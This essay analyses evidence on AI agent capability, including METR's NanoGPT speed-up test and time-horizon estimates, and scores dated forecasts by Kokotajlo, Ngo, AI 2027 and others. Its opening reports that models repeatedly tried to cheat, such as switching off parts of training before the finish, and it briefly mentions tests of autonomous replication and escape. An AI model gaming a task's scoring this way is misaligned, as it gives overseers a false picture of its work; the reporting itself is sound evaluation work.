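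METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up a training program, starting from the contest record of March 2026. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models also tried several times to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, but he considered most of them minor adjustments.

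At METR's assumed wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of work, so an employer who could hire an expert for less than about three working days would have done at least as well using the agent with the best model. That is surprisingly close to the time horizons on METR's chart, given that the people being compared with the agent were experts at this particular contest. The Decoder still calls these results underwhelming, since people had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest. The contest also gives a precise score after every attempt, which most research does not. METR did not test the strongest models of that summer or people working with agents.

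### More code and slightly more software

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters wrote a lot more code in the first month or two, but this advantage faded. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and the complexity of the code by about 40%, and both stayed high. More complex code is harder to change, which may partly explain why the advantage faded.

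MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At the upper end, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as without AI (2.8 divided by 1.3).

Neither study measures how often agents fail. Releases could lag behind code because people must review all of it, programmers use AI for code that was never worth releasing, or somebody still has to decide what customers want. Downloads depend on the number of customers, and faster coding doesn't create more customers. The studies show that the amount of code produced is a poor measure of delivered work, and this applies to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code too.

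### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, converts the companies' figures into a time horizon to compare them with METR's chart. By his calculation, agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. He gets about nine minutes from the same calculation on a similar chart that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon.

METR had not measured these models, so Naam estimated their horizons on its benchmark from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had measured, about five points on the index had corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. His estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times the Google figure. Naam concludes that the benchmark doesn't describe real research and that the gap is widening.

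Naam had already made one correction in the agents' favour, raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The correction matters because such failures affect short tasks too. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent that succeeds at 80% of the possible ones will appear to succeed at only 72%. If 20% are impossible, it would have to complete every possible one to reach 80% overall, however short the tasks. An 80% horizon taken from workplace records therefore depends heavily on how clearly people write their requests, although he thinks this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions.

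### How much of the gap survives

The choice of human worker explains a large part of the gap. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix METR's own software. OpenAI's researchers give agents work on systems the researchers know well. If the classifier estimated how long one of those researchers would need, a job it recorded as 16 minutes could take METR's contractors between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold, and Google's 41-fold gap to between 2-fold and 8-fold.

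That correction applies only if the classifier estimated times for an experienced insider. If it estimated them for a competent outsider, the two scales already match and the full gap remains. OpenAI describes the times only as estimates of human work, and an AI's estimate of how long a person would take could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the tasks took twice as long as the classifier estimated, the horizon would double and the gap would halve.

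Extrapolating from the index adds some uncertainty. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, although Mythos is an older model from another company and newer models would presumably do better.

At a 50% success rate, the difference in human times could explain the whole gap. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with the midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, presumably at a 50% success rate. Todd's estimate is 14 to 18 times as long, within METR's range for how much slower newcomers are.

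The remaining gap at 80% reliability probably reflects the untidiness of real work. The NanoGPT result supports this explanation, since the best agent kept up with experts on a budget equal to the price of 22 hours' work, and the research problem had an exact score. But this was only one problem, and the other models did worse. An employer who reads "nine hours at 80%" and plans to give an agent nine-hour jobs will be badly disappointed whichever explanation is right, though much of the disappointment will arise because the employer's staff could do the jobs rated at nine hours in far less time.

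### Whether the gap is growing

The horizon's growth is easier to judge than its size in one respect, because a uniform error in the human times doesn't affect growth. Naam found that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's figures for March and October offer a rough check over a slightly longer period.

The calculation below fits METR's curve to the two success rates for each month. The first two rows use each month's own slope, and the last two use the average of the March and October slopes.

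| Fitted to OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, one slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, one slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The 50% horizon grew about as fast as on METR's chart, where the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, so there is no sign of a widening gap at that success rate. The 80% horizon barely moved in seven months if the fit uses separate slopes, as Naam says, but quadrupled if it uses a single slope. Both 80% estimates are far shorter than the two-hour tasks used in the fit, so success rates on short tasks are a better guide, provided that bad requests don't distort them.

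Changes in what researchers delegate could move the results in either direction. Researchers may trust a better model with harder jobs, which would make the success rate at a given job length rise more slowly than the model improves. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. But researchers also learn what agents are good at, and may delegate more of that work. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of job, and agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of jobs writing code for serving models. If monitoring goes from a fifth of the jobs to half, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the model. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's own warning that, for this reason, its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

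Naam is therefore right that the 80% horizon may have grown slowly at OpenAI. If the separate slopes are right, the 50% horizon went from four times the 80% horizon in March to eight times in October. At a doubling time of five months, the lag between 50% and 80% success would have grown from 10 months to 15. But a few months of records from one company can't establish that the gap is widening, and Google's chart can't show growth because it covers a single period. OpenAI could settle much of this by giving old and new models the same sample of past requests and timing people on some of them.

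## Dated forecasts of language-model agents and how they scored

The writers of 2011 to 2019 did not say when agents would arrive. From 2021 on, several people predicted what language-model agents would be doing by a particular year. I score each forecast by quoting it where possible, restating it in testable form, and comparing its date with what had happened by early December 2026.

A forecast was about right if it missed by at most a year, or by at most half its lead time if that is shorter, so a forecast made one year ahead can miss by up to six months. Outside that margin, a forecast was too early if the predicted date came before the event and too late if it came after. A 50% chance by 2028 counts as a forecast of 2028. Forecasts that aren't yet due, or that nobody could agree how to test, are undecidable.

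### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

Fifteen months before ChatGPT, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, August 2021) forecast the next five years of AI as a story. In the story's 2022, people dream of an assistant that can hear "Buy me a USB stick", compare a few products and order one. By 2023 the hype is "insane", but most of the new apps don't work. In 2024 the systems write notes to themselves between steps, get "distracted" and drift into gibberish. They do some impressive things, but they can't yet do most tasks reliably. In 2026, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", and assistants do serious paid work.

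Kokotajlo's forecast, in testable form, is that companies sell agents that do valuable work in 2026, after several years in which agents often fail. Coding agents clearly fit that description, so the forecast was about right. It also included a delay before agents became reliable, which none of the earlier writers had described in this form. Karnofsky had expected people to hold agents back until they were confident the agents were safe, while Kokotajlo expected people to try them immediately and be disappointed, which is much closer to what happened with Auto-GPT.

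He was wrong about how companies would make language models into agents. He thought they would train them on games, beginning in 2025 with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. When Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he called this prediction "totally wrong", because companies had trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research instead. He also said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

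In the interview, Kokotajlo recalls having predicted computer-using agents for 2025, but the agents in his essay's 2025 section play Diplomacy, and the working assistants appear in 2026. Anthropic was selling computer use in October 2024, so he predicted the product launches slightly too late. He was too optimistic in writing that by 2026 agents would successfully do everything people had dreamed of doing with GPT-3. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports underwhelming results from OpenAI's Instant Checkout, a shopping feature piloted with Walmart, so having an agent buy the USB stick is still not an ordinary way to shop.

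### Forecasts based on early demonstrations

Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), published with videos of a model working in a web browser, predicted that "a few years from now" most interaction with computers would happen in natural language instead of through graphical interfaces, which would soon look as archaic as landline phones. If "a few" means three, the forecast was due in September 2025, and the one-year grace period has also passed. The forecast was too early, since most people still work by clicking and typing in ordinary programs, and only about a fifth of American firms told the Census Bureau in 2026 that they used AI at all.

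Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, made a bolder prediction in April 2023, within days of learning about Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. In Herd (2023), *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, he expected that within a year there would be "an internet full of LLM-bots" thinking things up and doing them. He conceded that the existing programs were limited and error-prone, but reasoned that improvements would come easily because developers had written the programs in days.

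Herd was too early. A fair test is whether ordinary internet users were regularly dealing with agents that could finish tasks by April 2024, or by October with the grace period, and they were not. In April, the best agent in the OSWorld paper completed 12% of the tasks, and Devin was available only to selected customers. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers did not get an agent that could act on websites until July 2025. Herd later said that progress had been a bit slower than he expected.

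He identified several problems that the quick demonstrations had hidden. He had expected step-by-step reasoning to work well by default. He thought it didn't because people rarely write out all of their reasoning, which left models with few examples to learn from. Companies had to train models specially for it, as OpenAI did with o1. Agents also struggled to read web pages from the underlying code, and developers spent time working around the failures until models could use screenshots. He added that companies had been keener to improve models than agents. The scaffold was as easy to write as he had expected, but most of the remaining work was on the model.

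In November 2023, Bill Gates predicted that software would "change completely" within five years and that anyone online would be able to have an AI-powered personal assistant far beyond the technology of the day (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder quotes him as saying, "You won’t have to use different apps for different tasks."

This forecast isn't due until November 2028 and can't yet be scored as a whole. The half about availability looks on track, since a paying customer can already get an assistant well beyond anything on sale in 2023. Apps, however, have not gone away. Observer reports that Walmart changed its plans and did better with Sparky, a chatbot inside its own app that about half of the app's users had tried.

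### Ngo's forecast by length of task

In spring 2023, nearly two years before METR published its time horizons, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed measuring AI by how long a person would need to do the same work. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) calls a system a *t*-AGI if, at most kinds of mental work, it outperforms most experts who are each given time *t*. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short text and blur an image in Photoshop. A one-hour AGI would have to do most white-collar tasks and run errands online, a one-day AGI to develop new apps and negotiate business deals, and a one-month AGI to found a start-up.

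This standard is much stricter than METR's, which requires success on only half of a set of mostly software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met METR's standard for one-hour tasks in February 2025 but fell far short of Ngo's.

Ngo expected long tasks to be hard because even people struggle to stay coherent over them, and because the longer a model works, the further its situation departs from anything in its training. Developers can also collect less training data about long tasks, because each attempt takes more time and computing power.

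He then listed things he thought AI would more likely than not do by the end of 2025. A commenter took the odds to apply to each item separately, in which case a few misses would not discredit the forecast. Six of the items concern agents, while several others, such as short films and peer review, have little to do with them.

- *Design, code and distribute whole apps, though not the most complex ones.* About right. By late 2025, Rodriguez reports, Anthropic said that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours and built an app resembling Slack, the office messaging service. That covers design and coding, though not distribution.
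- *Beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes.* Too early. The leading agent was completing about 61% of OSWorld's two-minute tasks that October, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in a shop.
- *Beat any human at writing down effective plans with many real-world steps.* Undecidable. Ngo explained that he meant beating each person across many fields, such as the businesses that hire the consultancy McKinsey. Nobody has run such a contest, and Ngo himself noted that a good plan is often to try something and see what happens.
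- *Pass ARC Evals' tests of autonomous replication, without being able to escape from a secure server.* Undecidable, because those early tests had no agreed pass mark.
- *Cooperate on a complex task without training in teamwork.* Undecidable. Agents in the AI Village divided up work from April 2025, but companies don't disclose enough about training to show that the skill was untaught.
- *Remain worse than the best humans at robustly pursuing a plan over several days.* About right. The long public runs of 2025 are full of agents that forgot their goal or acted on invented facts.

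The two firm hits and the firm miss show the same unevenness as other evidence from 2025. Ngo was right about programming and the limits on long plans, but he expected too much from agents doing small jobs on a screen. He said he actually expected his predictions to come true about nine months before the end of 2025, but had added time because other people would apply stricter standards. The app prediction would have been harder to defend without the extra time.

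Kokotajlo asked in the comments when agents would stay coherent over several days across a wide range of tasks. Ngo offered a "very haphazard" calculation. He took a working day as about 10,000 seconds, put existing systems at one second, and assumed *t* might grow tenfold every year and a half. On those assumptions, agents would reach several days in six or seven years, in 2029 or 2030.

This calculation depends heavily on the starting point. Ngo had also written that systems were close to being one-minute AGIs. If "several days" means 30,000 seconds, that is 4.5 factors of ten above one second, or almost seven years at his rate, but only 2.7 factors of ten above one minute, or about four years. His two descriptions of the AI of 2023 therefore give dates almost three years apart.

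Ngo's growth rate has held up better. A tenfold increase every 18 months means doubling about every 165 days, which is between METR's original estimate of 207 days and its later estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. At Ngo's rate, the horizon would grow from GPT-4's measured 3.5 minutes to about five hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, with five hours at the bottom of its range. Ngo's haphazard guess was therefore a bit slow for software, where agents may reach a horizon of several days before 2029, the year he forecast. His forecast still can't be scored for the wide range of tasks that Kokotajlo asked about.

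Kokotajlo disagreed, and thought *t* would grow slowly at first and then accelerate, because systems that could do most half-hour tasks would speed up AI research. He expected AI to at least match people by the end of 2027 at everything on Ngo's list of things people would still do better, except possibly manual labour. METR's findings at Anthropic give some support to the idea that AI would speed up AI research, but the end of 2027 is still a year away.

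Another commenter objected that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. He expected models to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, though this might take a person a month. But he thought language models would never be able to do a month of original work on a strange new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with a laser), because the engineer spends that month building up new concepts. Ngo agreed that models wouldn't become capable of all month-long tasks at the same time, but he expected smaller gaps between them than the commenter did. METR estimates that horizons differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, which supports the commenter's view of the gaps but not his claim that some work will always be beyond language models.

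### A survey and a drop-in worker

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do each of several tasks on its own by 2028. These included downloading and fine-tuning a large language model (training it further for a particular purpose) and building a website from scratch that could process payments.

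The fine-tuning forecast was almost certainly too late. In METR's NanoGPT test of July 2026, the best agents slightly sped up the training of a small language model. An agent that can do that should also be able to fine-tune an existing model, and the test came more than two years before the end of 2028. I count the payment-site forecast as undecidable. Agents can build sites that appear to take payments, but somebody would have to attack one to find out whether it was safe to use.

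Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, expected much more by a similar date. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted something like a drop-in remote worker by 2027. A company would onboard the agent like a new employee, and the agent would then use the company's messages, documents and software to do projects by itself.

He also thought that weaker systems would take a lot of tedious work to fit into a business, so many firms might get little from AI until the drop-in worker arrived, after which adoption could jump. The McKinsey figures for 2026 are consistent with the first half of this, since the share of firms reporting an effect on profit didn't grow, but they are equally consistent with agents being less useful than their sellers claim. Aschenbrenner's forecast has another year to run, so it can't be scored yet. However, no model that Epoch AI tested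 in 2026 met its standard for an employee, and the agents of December 2026 still need much of the integration work that a drop-in worker was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Three claims about the year of agents

In January 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about language models, predicted that agents would be endlessly hyped that year but remain far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. The Remote Labor Index is good evidence for this, since in October the best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. Coding fits the prediction less well, because it is too large an industry to count as a narrow use and coding agents were useful by the autumn. But programmers still had to read the agents' code, so the prediction was about right.

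Marcus also predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, scores the prediction as correct and thinks AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. Several of the tasks involve writing or understanding stories, so this result is weaker evidence about agents than the result of Marcus's other prediction.

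Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same month that in 2025 the first agents might "join the workforce" and materially change the output of companies. The word "might" means he can't strictly be wrong, but if we treat the statement as a forecast, the part about joining the workforce did well. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September, with usage up more than tenfold in three months. The part about company output did badly. Even in early 2026, METR couldn't show that AI made developers faster, and in August most firms in the McKinsey survey still reported no effect on profit. A few AI companies had probably changed their output by the middle of 2026, but companies in general had not, so Altman was too early.

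Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. He meant agents that people could hire, something like an employee or an intern. He thought the remaining problems were tractable but difficult, and said that when he averaged it out, solving them felt like it would take a decade.

Karpathy soon changed his mind about coding tools, but he didn't withdraw his forecast of a decade. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C* retells an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast in which Rob Wiblin discusses Karpathy's reaction to new coding agents that December. Karpathy wrote that "some powerful alien tool was handed around" and compared the effect on programmers to a magnitude 9 earthquake. Wiblin attributed the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out in November. Karpathy's forecast can't be scored until the 2030s, unless general-purpose agents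 arrive early enough to show clearly that he expected them too late.

Marcus's claim was about 2025, which ended just as many programmers were starting to trust agents with more of their work. If he had written "through 2026", the claim would have been much harder to defend for software, though not for office work.

Taylor quotes a forecast by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, that the share of working hours in which people use AI would grow from 2% to 18% by 2030. That is a little over three doublings in about five years, or one every 19 months, far slower than METR's time horizons have grown. Both trends could hold, since agents may get much better without many more people using them. The forecast can't be scored yet, and it will be weak evidence about agents anyway because it also counts chatbot use.

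### AI 2027

The most closely graded forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It uses the method of his 2021 essay but includes many more numbers. In the scenario, agents are unreliable in 2025, coding becomes largely automated in 2026, and during 2027 AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent.

The authors presented 2027 as uncertain. One of them wrote the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, which is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In an interview with *New York Times* columnist Douthat, Kokotajlo called the scenario a best guess but said he currently thought 2028 was more likely.

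AI 2027's forecasts about agents in 2025 were about right. It described personal assistants that could order a burrito but would "struggle to get widespread usage", while specialised coding and research agents began to change those fields. It called agents impressive in theory, "but in practice unreliable", and predicted that the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month. The forecasters later graded this as broadly accurate, and thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than they expected. Observer also credits them with predicting that agents would be weak consumer products and strong programmers.

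The authors graded the numbers by estimating how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. At a pace of *m*, an event that the scenario places *T* months after publication happens after *T*/*m* months, so 1× means on time. The scenario's takeoff, the period in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent, runs through 2027, roughly months 21 to 33. At the 65% pace the authors estimated for 2025, takeoff would run from about month 32 to month 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then adjusted for the slower growth they expected in computing power and staff, which moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

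The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. It is an average across several categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The paper favors the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which would otherwise dominate the result.

Two of the figures for agents are also disputable. The authors had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%, and they found this progress surprisingly slow. OpenAI's later audit of the test implies that a system that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would have scored about 84%. The forecast was slightly above what the test could properly measure, so the shortfall exaggerates how slowly coding agents improved. Progress on the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of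 the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error.

At 65% of the forecast pace, an event takes 54% longer than forecast. The scoring rule used here allows 50% for short forecasts, so the forecast counts as slightly too early. Later in 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, with a middle value of about 75%. At 75%, an event takes a third longer than forecast, which would count as about right.

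Kokotajlo's dates have also moved back and forth. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. After METR published its report on Anthropic in November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted his reaction: "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

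### Ahead of the scenario and far behind it

By November 2026, informed readers disagreed about whether AI progress was ahead of or behind *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz judged that METR's finding of a roughly doubled pace at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. In the same month, Naam calculated that the real research tasks agents could do were less than a hundredth as long as the scenario projected.

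Mowshowitz was looking at how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's central estimate for October was about 2. The figures measure slightly different things, in a way that favours Mowshowitz. METR estimated the pace of all progress on well-specified tasks, including the part that comes from growth in computing power, and it was confident that this growth had not sped up. If software research and computing power had each supplied half of the earlier progress, progress from software would have had to triple for the total to double.

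But METR's plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3, and AI may not have caused all of the increase. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

Naam was looking at how long a task agents can do in real research. His comparison therefore reflects both a forecast that ran too fast and a separate difference in measurement, since benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones and METR times newcomers. *AI 2027* based its forecast on METR's scale, and Naam acknowledges that the forecasters knew real work might differ. A fairer test measures both the forecast and the agents on that scale. *AI 2027*'s central curve put the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam's estimate for OpenAI's agents on METR's scale was roughly nine hours. The forecast is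 13 times that, a gap of 3.7 doublings, which would take about 16 months at 131 days each.

Even on its own scale, the *AI 2027* scenario is well over a year ahead of the evidence on task length, but it may be slightly behind on the speed of research. Both can be true if researchers don't need agents that work alone for weeks. METR heard at Anthropic that most of the benefit came from AI assistance that people still directed. A researcher who runs several agents on short jobs and corrects their mistakes can work much faster while the agents' horizon is still only hours. *AI 2027* seems to have predicted that task length and research speed would rise more closely together.

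Which of the two matters more for 2027 depends on whether the human steps soon become the bottleneck. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does, and warns that some people are overreacting. The central forecast of *AI 2027* can't be judged yet.

### The scores

The table leaves out three of Ngo's predictions for which there was no usable test.

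| Forecaster and date | Testable claim | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Agents do valuable paid work after years of unreliability | 2026 | About right |
| Adept, September 2022 | People control computers mostly in natural language | About 2025 | Too early |
| Herd, April 2023 | Working agents are common online | April 2024 | Too early |
| Ngo, spring 2023 | AI builds whole apps alone | End of 2025 | About right |
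| Ngo, spring 2023 | AI wins at any ten-minute computer task | End of 2025 | Too early |
| Ngo, spring 2023 | The best people are still better at plans lasting days | End of 2025 | About right |
| Ngo, spring 2023 | Agents stay coherent for several days | 2029 to 2030 | Undecidable; perhaps too late for software |
| AI Impacts survey, autumn 2023 | An agent fine-tunes a language model alone | 2028 | Too late |
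| AI Impacts survey, autumn 2023 | An agent builds a payment site alone | 2028 | Undecidable |
| Gates, November 2023 | Anyone online can have an agent that replaces apps | November 2028 | Undecidable |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Companies can hire a drop-in remote worker | 2027 | Undecidable |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Agents are still far from reliable | End of 2025 | About right |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Too early |
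| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Agents are weak assistants but useful programmers | 2025 | About right |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Its numerical predictions for 2025 | 2025 | Too early, narrowly |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | End of 2027 | Undecidable |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents comparable to employees take a decade | About 2035 | Undecidable |
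| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | People use AI in 18% of working hours | 2030 | Undecidable |

Of the 11 claims with a verdict, five were about right, five predicted dates that were too early and one predicted a date that was too late. Those that were too early mostly concerned wide use or ordinary work on a screen. Those that were about right concerned programming or said outright that agents would be unreliable.

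The sample is too poor for five to one to be strong evidence that people expected agents too soon. Adept was selling a product, and Altman was running a company that planned to sell one. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is famous largely because it came true, and similar essays that failed are hard to find. Ngo pointed out a milder version of this problem in his own case. He thought of his framework two years before he published it, and he wouldn't have published it if events had changed his mind.

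Nine of the 12 forecasts for 2025 that Taylor scores also expected too much of AI, and only one expected too little. One of the nine is the March 2025 claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor explains that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will be impressive. Obscure forecasters make the same kind of mistake. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gives an F to the 2022 prediction of an AI that could pick up a randomly chosen video game and usually earn at least one achievement in it.

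Scoring the forecasts now adds a further bias. A forecast that agents will arrive in one year can soon be shown to be too early, but a forecast of ten years can be shown to be too late only if agents arrive well ahead of time. Most of the forecasts that have resolved so far therefore had short deadlines, and people who set short deadlines tend to expect fast progress. The table also leaves out sceptics who said useful agents were a long way off without giving a year. One sceptic on Taylor's list who did give a date, Taylor G. Lunt, predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027.
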